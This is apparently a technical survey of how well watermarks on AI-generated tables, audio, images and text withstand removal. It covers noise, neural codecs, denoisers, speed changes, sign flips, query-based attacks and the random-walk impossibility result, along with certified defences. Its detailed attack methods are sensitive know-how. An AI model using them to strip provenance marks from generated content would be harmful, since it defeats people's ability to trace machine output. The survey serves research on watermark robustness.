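RaMark does far better than the other watermarks, and the attacker's best generators are the ones that preserve its mark. But detection fails while the data are still useful. If scores follow bell curves of equal width, an AUROC of 0.80 means the detector recognises only about 3% of marked tables at a false positive rate of 0.1%, while the data still support a model about four fifths as good. This test is strict because the detector takes the highest score over 100,000 possible owners, so an owner who checks only one key would do better.

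A useful table need not stay close to the marked one, though Che and colleagues assume it must. The unmarked table that the generator would otherwise have produced has no wave and is at least about as useful. Usefulness depends on closeness to the real data, and the wave is a small departure from them. An attacker who smoothed away only the wave could even improve the table. Retraining preserves the wave because a good generator copies whatever is in its training data, including parts that nobody needs.

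Their theorems don't close this gap. If $L_A$ and $L_B$ are the strengths of the wave before and after an attack, they prove that

$$P\big(|L_A-L_B|\ge\epsilon\big) \le 4\exp\!\left(-\frac{\ell\epsilon^2}{C_1}\right)+\frac{C_2W}{\epsilon},$$

where $\ell$ is the number of bins, $W$ is the Wasserstein distance between the two series of averages, and $C_1$ and $C_2$ depend on how widely the averages vary. The inequality is informative only if the right side is below 1. On Higgs, their other table, the longest signal that the detector recognised reliably had about 3,100 bins. Working through the constants for that length, the first term alone is at least 2, even for the largest change in strength that is possible. The theorem therefore doesn't rule out losing the mark at this scale, and the case for RaMark rests on its experiments.

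On a rough estimate, the detector would stop finding the wave when plain noise reaches between 30% and 40%. With bins 0.03 wide, the wave on Higgs had about 44 cycles in 1,129 bins, so one cycle covers roughly 0.8 units. Noise blurs the rows' positions and flattens the wave as it does the pattern of green intervals, but at a much larger scale. If the columns have a standard deviation of about 1, noise of 20% leaves 29% of the wave's height, noise of 30% leaves 6%, and noise of 50% leaves less than 0.1%. At the level where the detector fails, a correlation of 0.80 has fallen to about 0.7, and many buyers would still want such a table at a lower price.

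In Che and colleagues' own noise tests, RaMark had the highest or nearly the highest AUROC at every noise strength, and the accuracy of trained models fell steadily as the noise grew. These results support a gradual trade-off between erasing the watermark and keeping the data useful. Erasing RaMark's wave takes enough noise to make the data noticeably less useful, while green intervals can be erased with practically no loss.

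Che and colleagues did not test rounding, but it should do little harm to the watermark, because rounding to one decimal moves a value by at most 0.05, a small part of a cycle. Deleting rows is a greater threat because the detector relies on averages. When the bins on Higgs were so narrow that each held only four rows, the detection score fell from 1.00 to 0.26. An owner can widen the bins for a small extract, but only while they stay much narrower than one cycle of the wave. The attacker's data also contains the wave, which involves only four columns on House. Someone who knows the method could try many directions to find the wave, then flatten it. The published tests include no such attacker.

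## How do audio watermarks fare against noise that a listener would accept?

A digital recording is a long list of numbers that can each change slightly without harm. Most speech watermarks work on 16,000 numbers per second, so a five-second clip has 80,000 places to carry the mark. The amount each number can change varies from moment to moment, depending on what a listener would notice.

### Hiding under louder sounds

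A loud sound makes fainter sounds near it in time and pitch inaudible, an effect called masking. A watermark can therefore be fairly strong under a vowel but has to be very faint in a pause. *AudioSeal*, one of the most widely tested schemes, trains its encoder with a penalty modelled on masking, according to *Watermarking across Modalities for Content Tracing and Generative AI* (2025). The encoder adds a faint waveform to the finished recording. According to *Proactive Detection of Voice Cloning with Localized Watermarking* (2024), the detector scores every time step, so it can find a few seconds of generated speech inside a longer recording. It averages the scores to judge a whole clip.

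WavMark hides 32 bits in each one-second segment of audio. Some of those bits form a fixed pattern that the detector uses to find where a mark begins. If noise corrupts that pattern, the detector reports no mark, even if most of the other bits are intact. Timbre changes the strengths of the frequencies in each short window but not their timing. Timbre's detector reads a message from every window and averages the results.

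### Decibels and perceived quality

Audio researchers state noise levels as a *signal-to-noise ratio* (SNR), which compares the average power of the recording with that of the noise:

$$\text{SNR} = 10\log_{10}\frac{P_{\text{signal}}}{P_{\text{noise}}} .$$

Power grows with the square of amplitude, so the noise's amplitude is $10^{-\text{SNR}/20}$ times the recording's. That is a hundredth at 40 dB, a tenth at 20 dB, and about a third at 10 dB. At 0 dB the noise is as strong as the speech.

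SNR doesn't measure what people hear. ViSQOL estimates this automatically by modelling human hearing, and scores an altered recording's quality against a reference from 1 to 5. Liu, Guo and colleagues (2024), in *AudioMarkBench*, treat a score of 3 or more as good. Özer, Choi and colleagues (2025), in *A Comprehensive Real-World Assessment of Audio Watermarking Algorithms*, asked five expert listeners. All five agreed that Gaussian noise was almost imperceptible at an SNR of 40 to 60 dB, and audible but acceptable at 20 to 40 dB. The panel was small, and a listener would surely tolerate more noise in a phone call than in an audiobook, but 20 dB is a reasonable limit for what follows.

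### Plain noise

O'Reilly, Pardo and colleagues (2025), in *Deep Audio Watermarks are Shallow*, added white noise, which is equally strong at all frequencies, to 200 five-second clips of studio speech. They tested AudioSeal, WavMark, Timbre and two other schemes. MaskMark also changes the strengths of frequencies, and Collaborative Watermark has the network that synthesises the waveform write the mark. These are the true positive rates at a 1% false positive rate, with a predicted listener rating from 1 to 5:

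| White noise | AudioSeal | Timbre | MaskMark | WavMark | Collaborative | Predicted rating |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20 dB | 100% | 100% | 100% | 4% | 6% | 4.58 |
| 10 dB | 100% | 85% | 91% | 0% | 2% | 2.83 |
| 0 dB | 85% | 0% | 10% | 0% | 0% | 2.66 |

Three of the five schemes withstand all the noise that the expert listeners would accept, and the other two fail at 20 dB. AudioSeal still works when the noise is as strong as the voice.

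The size of the mark is a better explanation for these differences than training. WavMark fails even though its designers trained it with noise, while Timbre survives even though Özer and colleagues list no added noise among the distortions used to train it. They measured AudioSeal's mark at about 23 dB below the recording, Timbre's at 22 dB and WavMark's at 36 dB. Noise 20 dB below the recording has about 1.4 times the amplitude of AudioSeal's mark and six times that of WavMark's.

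Even so, WavMark's detector misses a lot of evidence. For a five-second clip at this noise level, the separation formula for added patterns gives about 45 for a detector that has the original recording and knows the exact mark. A blind detector can't reach that, but the mark is clearly still present in the clips where WavMark fails to find it.

Özer and colleagues tested how often detectors could read the whole message after Gaussian noise of 20 to 40 dB. AudioSeal's detector read 93% of messages correctly, Timbre's 80%, WavMark's 74% and SilentCipher's, which looks for a very faint mark, 29%. WavMark's 74% is consistent with its 4% detection rate in the table if the noise levels were spread evenly over the range and WavMark fails abruptly. A loss of 26% would then put the point of failure near 25 dB, so almost all messages would be lost at 20 dB. Liu and colleagues also found that Gaussian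 noise could remove WavMark's mark without spoiling the recording.

Ordinary background noise does less damage than white noise of about the same level. Between 20 and 35 dB, all four schemes in Özer and colleagues' test kept at least 93% of their messages. Background noise is often concentrated at low frequencies, where speech is already loud, while white noise also covers the quiet high frequencies. Wu, Huang and Toda (2026), in *NeuMark*, found the same tendency with pink noise, which is weaker at high frequencies. WavMark's bit accuracy was 100% after pink noise and 97% after white noise.

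Stated noise levels aren't fully comparable between studies. A detector that works at 16,000 samples per second discards frequencies above 8,000 hertz. In a recording with 44,100 samples per second, like those of O'Reilly and colleagues, that removes about 64% of white noise spread over the full range, so a signal-to-noise ratio of 20 dB becomes about 24 dB at the detector. *AudioMarkBench* used recordings with 16,000 samples per second, so none of the noise is removed this way. It also kept the thresholds it had set on clean recordings, while O'Reilly and colleagues set a new one for each kind of damage. Both choices make its test harder, and AudioSeal missed some marks there at 20 dB.

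Liu and colleagues compared groups of speakers using 20,000 clips in 25 languages. Under Gaussian noise, all the detectors missed more marks in women's voices than in men's. The miss rate also varied by language and was relatively low in Georgian. An average detection rate can therefore overstate how well a watermark works for some of the people it is supposed to protect from voice cloning.

As with images, a larger mark resists noise better. Özer and colleagues retrained SilentCipher on their own distortions, and the share of messages that survived Gaussian noise of 20 to 40 dB rose from 29% to 96%. They also let the mark become louder, from 49 dB to 32 dB below the recording, or about seven times as large. SilentCipher's ViSQOL score fell only from 4.98 to 4.88, so the original mark had been fainter than it needed to be.

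### Speech and music

Watermarks survive about equally well in speech and music in most of these tests. Across all the audible distortions that Özer and colleagues tried, AudioSeal's detector read an average of 72% of messages in speech and 68% in music, and Timbre's read 78% in both, although the designers had trained both schemes only on speech. The gap was wider for SilentCipher, at 62% in speech and 49% in music. These averages include compression, filtering and other damage, so they don't show how speech and music compare under noise alone.

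### Codecs that keep only what matters to a listener

A codec compresses a recording and rebuilds it. Older codecs such as MP3 discard detail that a model of hearing classifies as inaudible. Watermarking methods often use similar models to choose where to embed the watermark, as *Audio Codec Augmentation for Robust Collaborative Watermarking of Speech Synthesis* (2024) points out, so these codecs can discard the detail that carries it.

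A neural codec's encoder turns each short stretch of sound into a list of numbers and replaces the list with the nearest entry in a learned codebook. A second codebook encodes what the first missed, a third encodes what is still missing, and so on. The decoder builds a new waveform from the entries. One version of a codec called DAC handles 75 stretches per second with 32 codebooks of 1,024 entries. Each entry takes 10 bits, so the stream needs 24 kbps, compared with 384 kbps for the uncompressed sound. Newer codecs need only about 1 kbps. A small change such as a watermark often disappears when the encoder picks the nearest entry, and the decoder fills in plausible detail without it, much as a diffusion model does when it regenerates an image.

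*VoxWatermark* (Sedaghati, Wang and colleagues, 2026) shows how poorly SNR describes the effect of a neural codec. After compression with EnCodec at 1.5 kbps, the SNR was 1.15 dB, which means the error was almost as large as the recording. Yet the ViSQOL score, which estimates perceived quality, was 3.31, slightly better than the 3.19 for vehicle noise at 10 dB. The codec had produced a very different waveform that sounded similar to the original.

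O'Reilly and colleagues provide the best direct comparison between added noise and a neural codec. Speech passed through SpeechTokenizer, a neural codec running at 4 kbps, had a predicted rating of 4.59, almost the same as speech with white noise added at 20 dB. Speech-recognition software made equally few errors on both. But the detectors recognised 100% of AudioSeal, Timbre and MaskMark clips after the noise, and 0%, 3% and 4% respectively after the codec.

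Juvela (2026), in *Cross-Codec Robustness in Speech Watermarking*, tested newer codecs on 1,000 recordings. The last column shows Juvela's own scheme, which learned to survive the codecs Mimi and SNAC during training. These are again true positive rates at a 1% false positive rate:

| Treatment | AudioSeal | WavMark | Juvela's scheme |
|---|---|---|---|
| Background noise | 99.9% | 98.3% | 88.5% |
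| MP3, 32 kbps | 100% | 100% | 87.2% |
| EnCodec, 12 kbps | 99.2% | 2.5% | 97.9% |
| EnCodec, 6 kbps | 62.7% | 0.5% | 97.9% |
| DAC, 8 kbps | 100% | 99.4% | 98.0% |
| SpeechTokenizer, 4 kbps | 2.2% | 2.2% | 62.6% |
| NanoCodec, 1.9 kbps | 0.9% | 0.4% | 77.2% |
| Mimi, 1.1 kbps | 1.3% | 0.2% | 83.6% |
| Reverberation | 81.7% | 100% | 25.4% |

AudioSeal, which was trained on EnCodec, survives that codec at 12 kbps but not the low-bitrate codecs left out of its training. Juvela's scheme survives those better, but it is weaker against noise and very weak against reverberation. In a listening test with 26 people, none of the marked recordings was clearly distinguishable in quality from the originals, so the extra resistance to codecs did not obviously reduce sound quality.

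Results for DAC, a neural codec, conflict. Juvela reports that 99.4% of WavMark's marks survive it, while O'Reilly and colleagues report 0%. Juvela's method may explain the difference. Juvela told the detector where each one-second segment began and counted all the matching bits, so the remaining bits still counted if the start pattern was damaged. Wu and colleagues provide some support for this explanation. After DAC at 24,000 samples per second, 91% of WavMark's bits were right, but the detection score was 0.55, where 0.5 is guessing. Survival also depends on the codec's settings. With the 16,000-sample version, WavMark's bit accuracy fell to 50%. In *Latent Audio Watermarking for Robustness to Neural Codec Resynthesis* (2026), AudioSeal's detection rate rose from 55% to 91% as DAC went from seven codebooks to nine.

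Reading the message is again harder than detecting the mark. Özer and colleagues couldn't recover a single complete message from any of their four schemes after DAC, even after retraining two of them on it. They argue that if codecs and watermarks both keep improving, codecs will end up removing the watermarks, because a perfect codec would discard everything that a listener can't hear. Their argument is convincing for marks that are truly inaudible. A generator could instead hide a mark in its choice of pitch and timing, since a sentence can be spoken in many equally acceptable ways and a codec has to preserve the one chosen. O'Reilly and colleagues note that schemes working on finished audio can't alter those choices.

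Neural codecs may be less of a threat to watermarks in music, because six of the eight in O'Reilly and colleagues' test were built for speech and would probably damage a song. But EnCodec and DAC also handle music, and they defeated most of the schemes in Özer and colleagues' mixed collection.

### Noise followed by a denoiser, and changes that add no noise

O'Reilly and colleagues also cleaned noisy recordings with a generative denoiser. With white noise at 20 dB, denoising lowered the detection rate to 4% or less for all five schemes and raised the predicted rating to 4.75. It also changed the voice somewhat, as a speaker-recognition score, where 1 means an identical voice, fell from 0.90 after the noise to 0.81 after the denoiser. That may not matter for an anonymous narrator, but it makes the recording unsuitable if it has to sound like a particular person.

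Some edits remove marks without adding noise. When O'Reilly and colleagues changed the playback speed by up to 5%, detection fell to 15% for AudioSeal, 27% for Timbre and 0% for WavMark, while the audio kept a predicted rating of 4.81. The speed change misaligns the recording with the detector's pattern, as shifting or rotating does with an image. Detection still reached 100% for MaskMark and Collaborative Watermark.

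Flipping the sign of every number in a recording makes no audible difference, but in Özer and colleagues' test it left only 18% of AudioSeal's message bits correct. Most of the bits had reversed, so a detector that also checked the recording with the signs flipped back could probably read them. Retraining raised the share of correct bits to 98%.

### Has any scheme passed every test?

None of the five schemes that O'Reilly and colleagues tested withstood every kind of change. Newer schemes put the watermark in a neural codec's internal representation, so that it is part of the information codecs keep. Kumara (2026) reports in *How Fragile Is Your Watermark?* that four such schemes, including VoiceMark, resisted every attack in the study, none of which required training a model.

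In Wu and colleagues' tests, however, VoiceMark's bit accuracy was only 55% after WavTokenizer, a codec that uses a single codebook. That is barely better than guessing. Their own scheme, NeuMark, had a bit accuracy of at least 92% after EnCodec and DAC and nearly 100% under white and pink noise, but only 54% after WavTokenizer.

Watermarks written inside a codec can also reduce sound quality more than other watermarks, because the codec rebuilds the recording before anyone attacks it. Wu and colleagues compared watermarked speech with the original recording using PESQ, an older speech-quality score with a maximum of about 4.5. AudioSeal scored 4.4, and TraceableSpeech, which uses a codec, scored 2.5. TraceableSpeech scored 4.2 when compared with the codec's own unmarked output, so most of the loss came from the codec rather than the watermark.

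## What can designers do, and what can be proved about robustness?

Codec-based watermarks reduce sound quality, and most other ways of making a watermark more robust also have drawbacks. They make the watermark more visible or less secret, shorten the message it can carry, or take more computing time.

### Remedies and their prices

The simplest remedy is a larger mark. *WaterFlow* (2025) hides a learned mark in part of an image's compressed representation. Tripling the radius of that part raised detection from 81% to 98% after Gaussian noise and from 72% to 92% after regeneration, while PSNR fell by half a decibel. But even the smallest mark had a PSNR below 26 dB, which makes it about five times as large as a 40 dB mark, so the scheme itself causes most of the distortion. Tripling the radius hardly helped against rotation, where detection was 29% for the smallest mark, 58% for the middle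 one and 34% for the largest.

Training the detector on noisy examples improves robustness with less effect on visibility. In *Certifiably Robust Image Watermark*, Jiang, Guo and colleagues (2024) trained the HiDDeN scheme with and without Gaussian noise and tuned both versions to the same image quality, a structural similarity of 0.94. The version trained on noise was clearly more robust. *Training robust watermarking model may hurt authentication!* (2026) describes a less obvious drawback. The changes HiDDeN makes to pictures form a separate cluster for each of four users, so an outsider might learn whose mark a picture carries without having the key.

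Error-correcting codes help recover a watermark's message. If 20% of the bits are wrong, embedding each bit five times and taking the majority lowers the error rate to about 6%, but 256 embedded bits then hold a message of only 51 bits. The best possible code could fit about 71. With 40% of the bits wrong, the limit is about 7. Repetition does little for detection, because the detector already adds up the evidence from all the bits.

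A designer can also move the mark out of fine texture, which regeneration tends to rewrite. In *WaterVIB*, He and colleagues add a layer to the decoder that injects random noise during training and penalises information about the picture that isn't needed to recover the message. On HiDDeN, a moderate penalty cut the share of wrong bits from 21% to 12%, but a stronger one raised it again. On EditGuard, the layer lowered errors after JPEG compression from about 10 bits in 1,000 to less than 1, with almost no loss in PSNR. Gaussian noise caused very few errors even without the layer.

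After regeneration with Stable Diffusion 2, EditGuard's error rate fell from 49% to 35%. That is still far too high to read a 100-bit message, but the drop helps detection. If the errors are independent, a detector with a false positive rate of 0.1% would recognise about 44% of the regenerated pictures, up from almost none. The tradeoff was that errors rose from 30% to 33% in a test that replaced parts of the marked picture with unmarked material.

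Hiding a watermark in a diffusion model's starting noise ties it to the picture's layout. Yeh and colleagues warn that this makes the watermark sensitive to small spatial distortions, because neither generating an image nor running the model backwards is invariant to them.

The remaining remedy is to keep evidence outside the pixels. Signed metadata can back up a watermark because the two fail for different reasons. A watermark can also carry a short identifier that points to a stored copy of the metadata, though this works only while the identifier is readable.

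A provider can instead store a fingerprint of every output, such as a perceptual hash, a short code that stays nearly the same when a picture changes slightly. The provider can then compare a suspect picture's hash with its records. Adding noise to a picture can't erase the provider's record of it. *Double Down on Defense* (2026) makes matching more reliable by adding an imperceptible change to the reference picture when the owner publishes it. The drawbacks are storage, a central lookup and false matches. With ten billion stored pictures and one false match per billion comparisons, an unrelated picture would match about ten records on average.

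### A guarantee against every small change

None of these remedies guarantees robustness by itself. Jiang and Gong, who had earlier shown how easily targeted changes defeat HiDDeN, worked with colleagues to provide a guarantee using randomised smoothing, a method from research on image classifiers. The detector makes thousands of copies of the suspect picture, adds fresh Gaussian noise to each, decodes them all, and takes the median bit accuracy as its score.

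Suppose an attacker changes the picture by a Euclidean length $R$. The new median can't be lower than the value below which a share

$$\Phi(-R/\sigma)$$

of the original noisy scores lie. With σ = 0.1, this is the 16th percentile for $R$ = 0.1 and roughly the worst score in 740 for $R$ = 0.3. If even that score is above the detection threshold, no change of that length can remove the mark. This holds for attackers who know the message, the decoder and the smoothing procedure. The method also limits forgery, where someone tries to make an unmarked picture look marked.

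The guarantee covers very small changes, however. The main experiments use 10,000 noisy copies and a confidence level of 99.9%. With those settings the method can't certify a radius above about 0.32, because 10,000 samples say too little about rarer scores. The pictures have 128 by 128 pixels in three colours, or 49,152 values. If each value runs from 0 to 1, the radius compares with ordinary changes as follows:

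| Change | Euclidean length |
|---|---|
| Rounding every value to one of 256 levels | 0.25 |
| Largest change these settings can certify | 0.32 |
| A watermark or edit at a PSNR of 40 dB | 2.2 |
| A compressed copy at a PSNR of 35 dB | 3.9 |
| Gaussian noise of σ = 0.1 | 22 |

The certificate covers little more than the changes made by saving the picture in an ordinary file format. Using more noisy copies would barely help, since doubling the certified radius to about 0.6 would take around seven billion of them. Stronger smoothing noise would extend the radius only while the decoder can still read the noisy copies, and the team found that too much noise weakened the guarantee.

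Smoothing works better in practice than it is guaranteed to. With only 100 noisy copies, the smoothed detector missed almost no pictures after JPEG compression down to a quality setting of 20, where the ordinary detector missed a quarter. *Double Down on Defense* uses the same method to certify fingerprint matches.

Some proofs limit the change to each value instead of the overall length of the change. *Spread them Apart* (2025) hides each bit in the difference between two secretly chosen values, so an attacker has to move at least one of them by half that difference to reverse the bit. If every pair differs by 0.04, no change below 0.02 per value can reverse any bit. In the 128-pixel picture, changing every value by 0.019 would give a length of 4.2, about 13 times the smoothing radius. But changing a single value by 0.1 can reverse a bit in this scheme, even though that change is well within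 the smoothing radius.

### Codes that look like chance

Christ and Gunn (2024), in *Pseudorandom Error-Correcting Codes*, prove that a text watermark can survive a constant share of random errors and that nobody without the key can detect it. The key lists many small sets of positions in a string of bits. The encoder produces a string that looks random, except that the bits in most of these sets add up to an even number. The language model uses this string in place of random numbers when it chooses words, so the bits assigned to its words tend to agree with the string. To test a passage, the detector counts how many sets have an even sum, which is about half of them in unmarked text.

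The theorem covers random errors in fewer than half of the bits. A random replacement changes a token's bit half of the time, so replacing 90% of the tokens changes about 45% of the bits, which is within the limit. The watermark also survives random deletion of any share of the text below 100%, if the text rarely repeats words. In both cases, enough text must remain, with enough freedom in the choice of words.

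Detecting the mark after tokens have been replaced can take a great deal of text. A set of $t$ positions is informative only if none of its tokens has changed, so replacing a share ε of the tokens multiplies the surplus of even sums by $(1-\varepsilon)^t$. A green-list mark weakens in the same way when its context is $t-1$ tokens long. With $t$ = 10, reaching a z-score of 3.09 takes at least 830 sets after 20% replacement and about 260,000 after 40%, even if the original text followed the string perfectly. The string also has to be longer than the number of sets, so detection after 40% replacement needs a text of several hundred thousand bits.

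Enough samples can reveal a green list, but an efficient observer cannot detect the mark from Christ and Gunn's code, however many texts it collects. No efficiently computable measure of quality can therefore detect a loss from the mark either. Both results assume that certain noisy systems of equations are hard to tell from random ones, which is a standard but unproven assumption in cryptography.

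The errors also have to be independent of the key. Christ and Gunn corrected an earlier version of their proof because edits to one block of text could depend on the key through earlier blocks. They now encrypt each block's string separately.

Insertions are harder to handle than replacements because they shift all later positions. *High-Rate Public-Key Pseudorandom Codes for Edit Errors* (2026) reports that earlier codes for insertions needed either a large alphabet, which requires more freedom in the text, or a less standard assumption. It constructs codes with a smaller alphabet that carry longer messages, but calls the existing theory "far from satisfactory".

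### When the errors are aimed

In images, such a code can determine the signs of the values in a diffusion model's starting noise. Random errors then do little harm, but an attacker who recovers the starting noise can reverse the signs of the values closest to zero with tiny changes. By a rough calculation, reversing 30% of the signs this way needs a change about an eleventh as long as random noise that reverses the same number.

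An earlier defence rotated the starting noise in a secret direction to hide from attackers which values carried the signs. Lee and Chang broke it with about 268 million detector queries, which took 23 hours on five graphics processors. Their own scheme uses a fresh rotation for half of the dimensions in every image, so what an attacker learns from one image doesn't carry over to the next. Against this scheme, aimed changes do no better than random noise $\sqrt{2}$ times as large.

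Lee and Chang's proof assumes that the cryptographic components are secure and that the attacker fixes all queries in advance. An attacker who chooses each query after seeing the previous answer could probably recover both rotations, though again only with a huge number of queries. Lee and Chang outline such an attack and leave a defence to future work.

The test of plain noise used 100 images at each setting. At σ = 0.10, the detector recognised 96% of images from Stable Diffusion 2.1 and 98% from the larger SDXL model, and it read a full 512-bit message in 92% and 94% of cases respectively. With so few images, a measured 96% is compatible with a true rate from about 90% to 99%. The mark also survived regeneration with up to 70 noise steps, which is mild compared with the heaviest attacks on other schemes. The main drawback is the extra time. Marking an SDXL image adds 1.2 seconds to a generation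 time of 7.3 seconds, and decoding takes 1.9 seconds.

### A random walk away from the watermark

In *Watermarks in the Sand*, Zhang, Edelman and colleagues (2023) call a watermark *strong* if an attacker with realistic computing power can't remove it without a significant loss of quality, and *weak* if it resists only a specified set of changes. They prove that strong watermarking is impossible if the attacker can judge whether an output answers the prompt as well as the original did, and can make small random changes that have a fair chance of preserving that quality.

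The attacker repeatedly changes a few words or repaints a small patch, keeping each result only if it is at least as good as the original. These changes form a random walk, and after enough steps its position no longer depends on its starting point. Since the attacker also never uses the key, the final output is independent of the key, and the detector flags it no more often than the false positive rate allows.

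In the basic theorem, the attack succeeds with probability about $(1-\text{FPR})/2$, or 45% at a false positive rate (FPR) of 10%. The factor of one half comes from assuming only that the walk works from outputs of at least median quality. If it works from nearly all outputs, the probability approaches $1-\text{FPR}$.

To test the attack, Zhang and colleagues watermarked 200-token news passages written by the Llama 2 model. A smaller model proposed replacement phrases, and another model judged the results. The average z-score fell from 6.2 to 1.6 for the green-list scheme and from 8.2 to 1.5 for a variant called Unigram. GPT-4 preferred the original passages only slightly over the altered ones. It strongly preferred the watermarked passage in all 40 comparisons with the smaller model's own writing, so the smaller model couldn't have written comparable text unaided.

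Zhang and colleagues stopped the walks once the average result was no longer significant at the 5% level, before the mark had vanished completely. They expect longer walks to remove more of it. If ten attacked passages from the same writer each keep a z-score of 1.6, their combined score is about 5, which is strong evidence of a watermark.

They also attacked Stable Signature and an older frequency-transform mark by repainting small squares of each image 100 times. The average p-values rose from below 0.00002 to 0.06 and 0.21 respectively, again with a slight loss of quality.

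### Why both kinds of proof can be right

These theorems appear to disagree about whether watermarks can be robust, but they concern different attackers:

| Result | Changes it covers | Main conditions |
|---|---|---|
| Jiang and colleagues | Any change up to a small Euclidean length | Thousands of noisy copies for each picture |
| *Spread them Apart* | Any change that moves no value by more than a set amount | Large enough differences within pairs |
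| Christ and Gunn | Random errors in a constant share of the text | Long, varied text and errors independent of the key |
| Lee and Chang | Changes of limited length in the starting noise | Detector queries fixed in advance |
| Zhang and colleagues | Any change that preserves quality | A judge of quality and a walk that reaches most good outputs |

The proofs of robustness assume limits on how much an attacker changes the content or on what the attacker knows. Zhang and colleagues limit only the loss of quality, so their attacker can end up with a very different picture or essay. For example, if each of the 100 squares covered 2% of the image, the attack repainted about 87% of it at least once. No certificate in the table covers a change that large. The impossibility theorem does not rule out weak watermarks, which Zhang and colleagues consider useful for making misuse more expensive.

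Many of the changes people make to content fall between the two. Noise with σ = 0.1 has a length about 70 times the radius that smoothing can certify, yet well-trained detectors often still find the watermark. For changes of that size, experiments are still the best evidence.

### Does the impossibility proof apply in practice?

Zhang and colleagues defend the assumption about judging quality by arguing that checking an answer is no harder than producing it, so even the watermarked model could serve as the judge. The argument is convincing for fluency and general relevance but less so for accuracy, because a judge can miss a changed dose in a medical summary. An attacker who needs every fact to be right has to check the facts, although better models make that easier too.

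The assumption about small changes is more doubtful. The walk has to reach most good outputs through a chain of other good outputs in a reasonable number of steps. For example, an essay prompt might allow either side of an argument. An essay halfway between the two may contradict itself, so a judge would reject the steps that lead from one side to the other. If the watermark depends on which side the model took, the walk might never remove it.

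Zhang and colleagues reply that watermarking itself needs a large set of good outputs. If a set of equations has only one correct solution, an attacker can't walk to another good output, but the model can't embed a mark either. This reply covers the case of a single good output but not that of the two essays, because a model can choose between distant outputs when it starts writing, while an attacker has to get from one to the other in small steps. The theorem is therefore strongest against marks in wording and texture, and weaker against marks in large choices.

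Christ and Gunn describe the result more cautiously than its title does. They say that seeing one good response makes it easier to sample a random one, so a watermarked model always helps somewhat in producing unmarked text. The amount of help depends on how quickly the walk moves through the good outputs, which the theorem does not establish.

The attacker in the proof also knows the prompt. Yossef, Patashnik and Zamir (2026), in *Distortion-Free Semantic Watermarks for Black-Box Generative Models*, argue that someone who sees only the output can't tell which parts of its meaning came from the prompt and which from the model's random choices, so removing those choices would risk damaging something that mattered. This protects against a stranger who finds a marked picture, but does little against a student or spammer who wrote the prompt.

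### A mark in the choice between whole images

Yossef and colleagues build a watermark on such large choices. For each prompt, the generator makes several complete images. An encoder gives each image a short code. It is trained to separate different images from the same prompt but keep edited copies of an image together. A secret key assigns a score to every code, and a rule that favours high scores selects the image to release. The detector computes the code of a suspect image and looks up its score. The scheme does not alter any pixels, and it works with generators whose internals are closed.

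Averaged over all possible keys, marked images have exactly the same distribution as ordinary ones. A company would keep one key, so the team also measured the effect of a fixed key. The FID between marked and ordinary images was between 4.75 and 5.22, compared with 4.64 between two sets of ordinary images and 5.61 for Tree-Ring.

The weakness is detection from a single image. If an ordinary image triggers the detector with a probability equal to the FPR, the chance that at least one of $N$ candidates triggers it is at most $N$ times as high. Hence

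$$\text{TPR} \le N \cdot \text{FPR}.$$

With 32 candidates and a false-positive rate of 0.1%, the detector can recognise at most 3.2% of marked images, even with no noise. The scheme is therefore better suited to collections of images from one source, such as a social-media profile. With 32 candidates, the AUROC rose from 0.92 for one image to 1.00 for ten. With OpenAI's closed image generator and eight candidates, it rose from 0.82 for one image to 0.98 for five.

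Yossef and colleagues tested robustness mostly on single images, at a very loose false positive rate of 20%. Tree-Ring and two related schemes did better than the new scheme after compression and changes in appearance. The new scheme was slightly ahead after geometric changes, with 49% detection against 47% for Tree-Ring, and further ahead after 80 local edits with a generative image editor, at 70% against 60%. This supports the idea that a mark in the content can survive some edits that rewrite pixels, though 80 edits are too few to measure the difference precisely.

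How well the mark survives depends almost entirely on the encoder. Across 20 kinds and strengths of damage, the mark survived more often when the encoder's outputs for the edited and original images were more similar, with a rank correlation of about 0.99. The proof of robustness likewise covers only edits that change the encoder's output slightly. As with Tree-Ring, an attacker with a copy of the encoder might be able to remove the mark without changing the picture's content. Releasing one image also requires generating up to 32, which may cost too much for a popular service.
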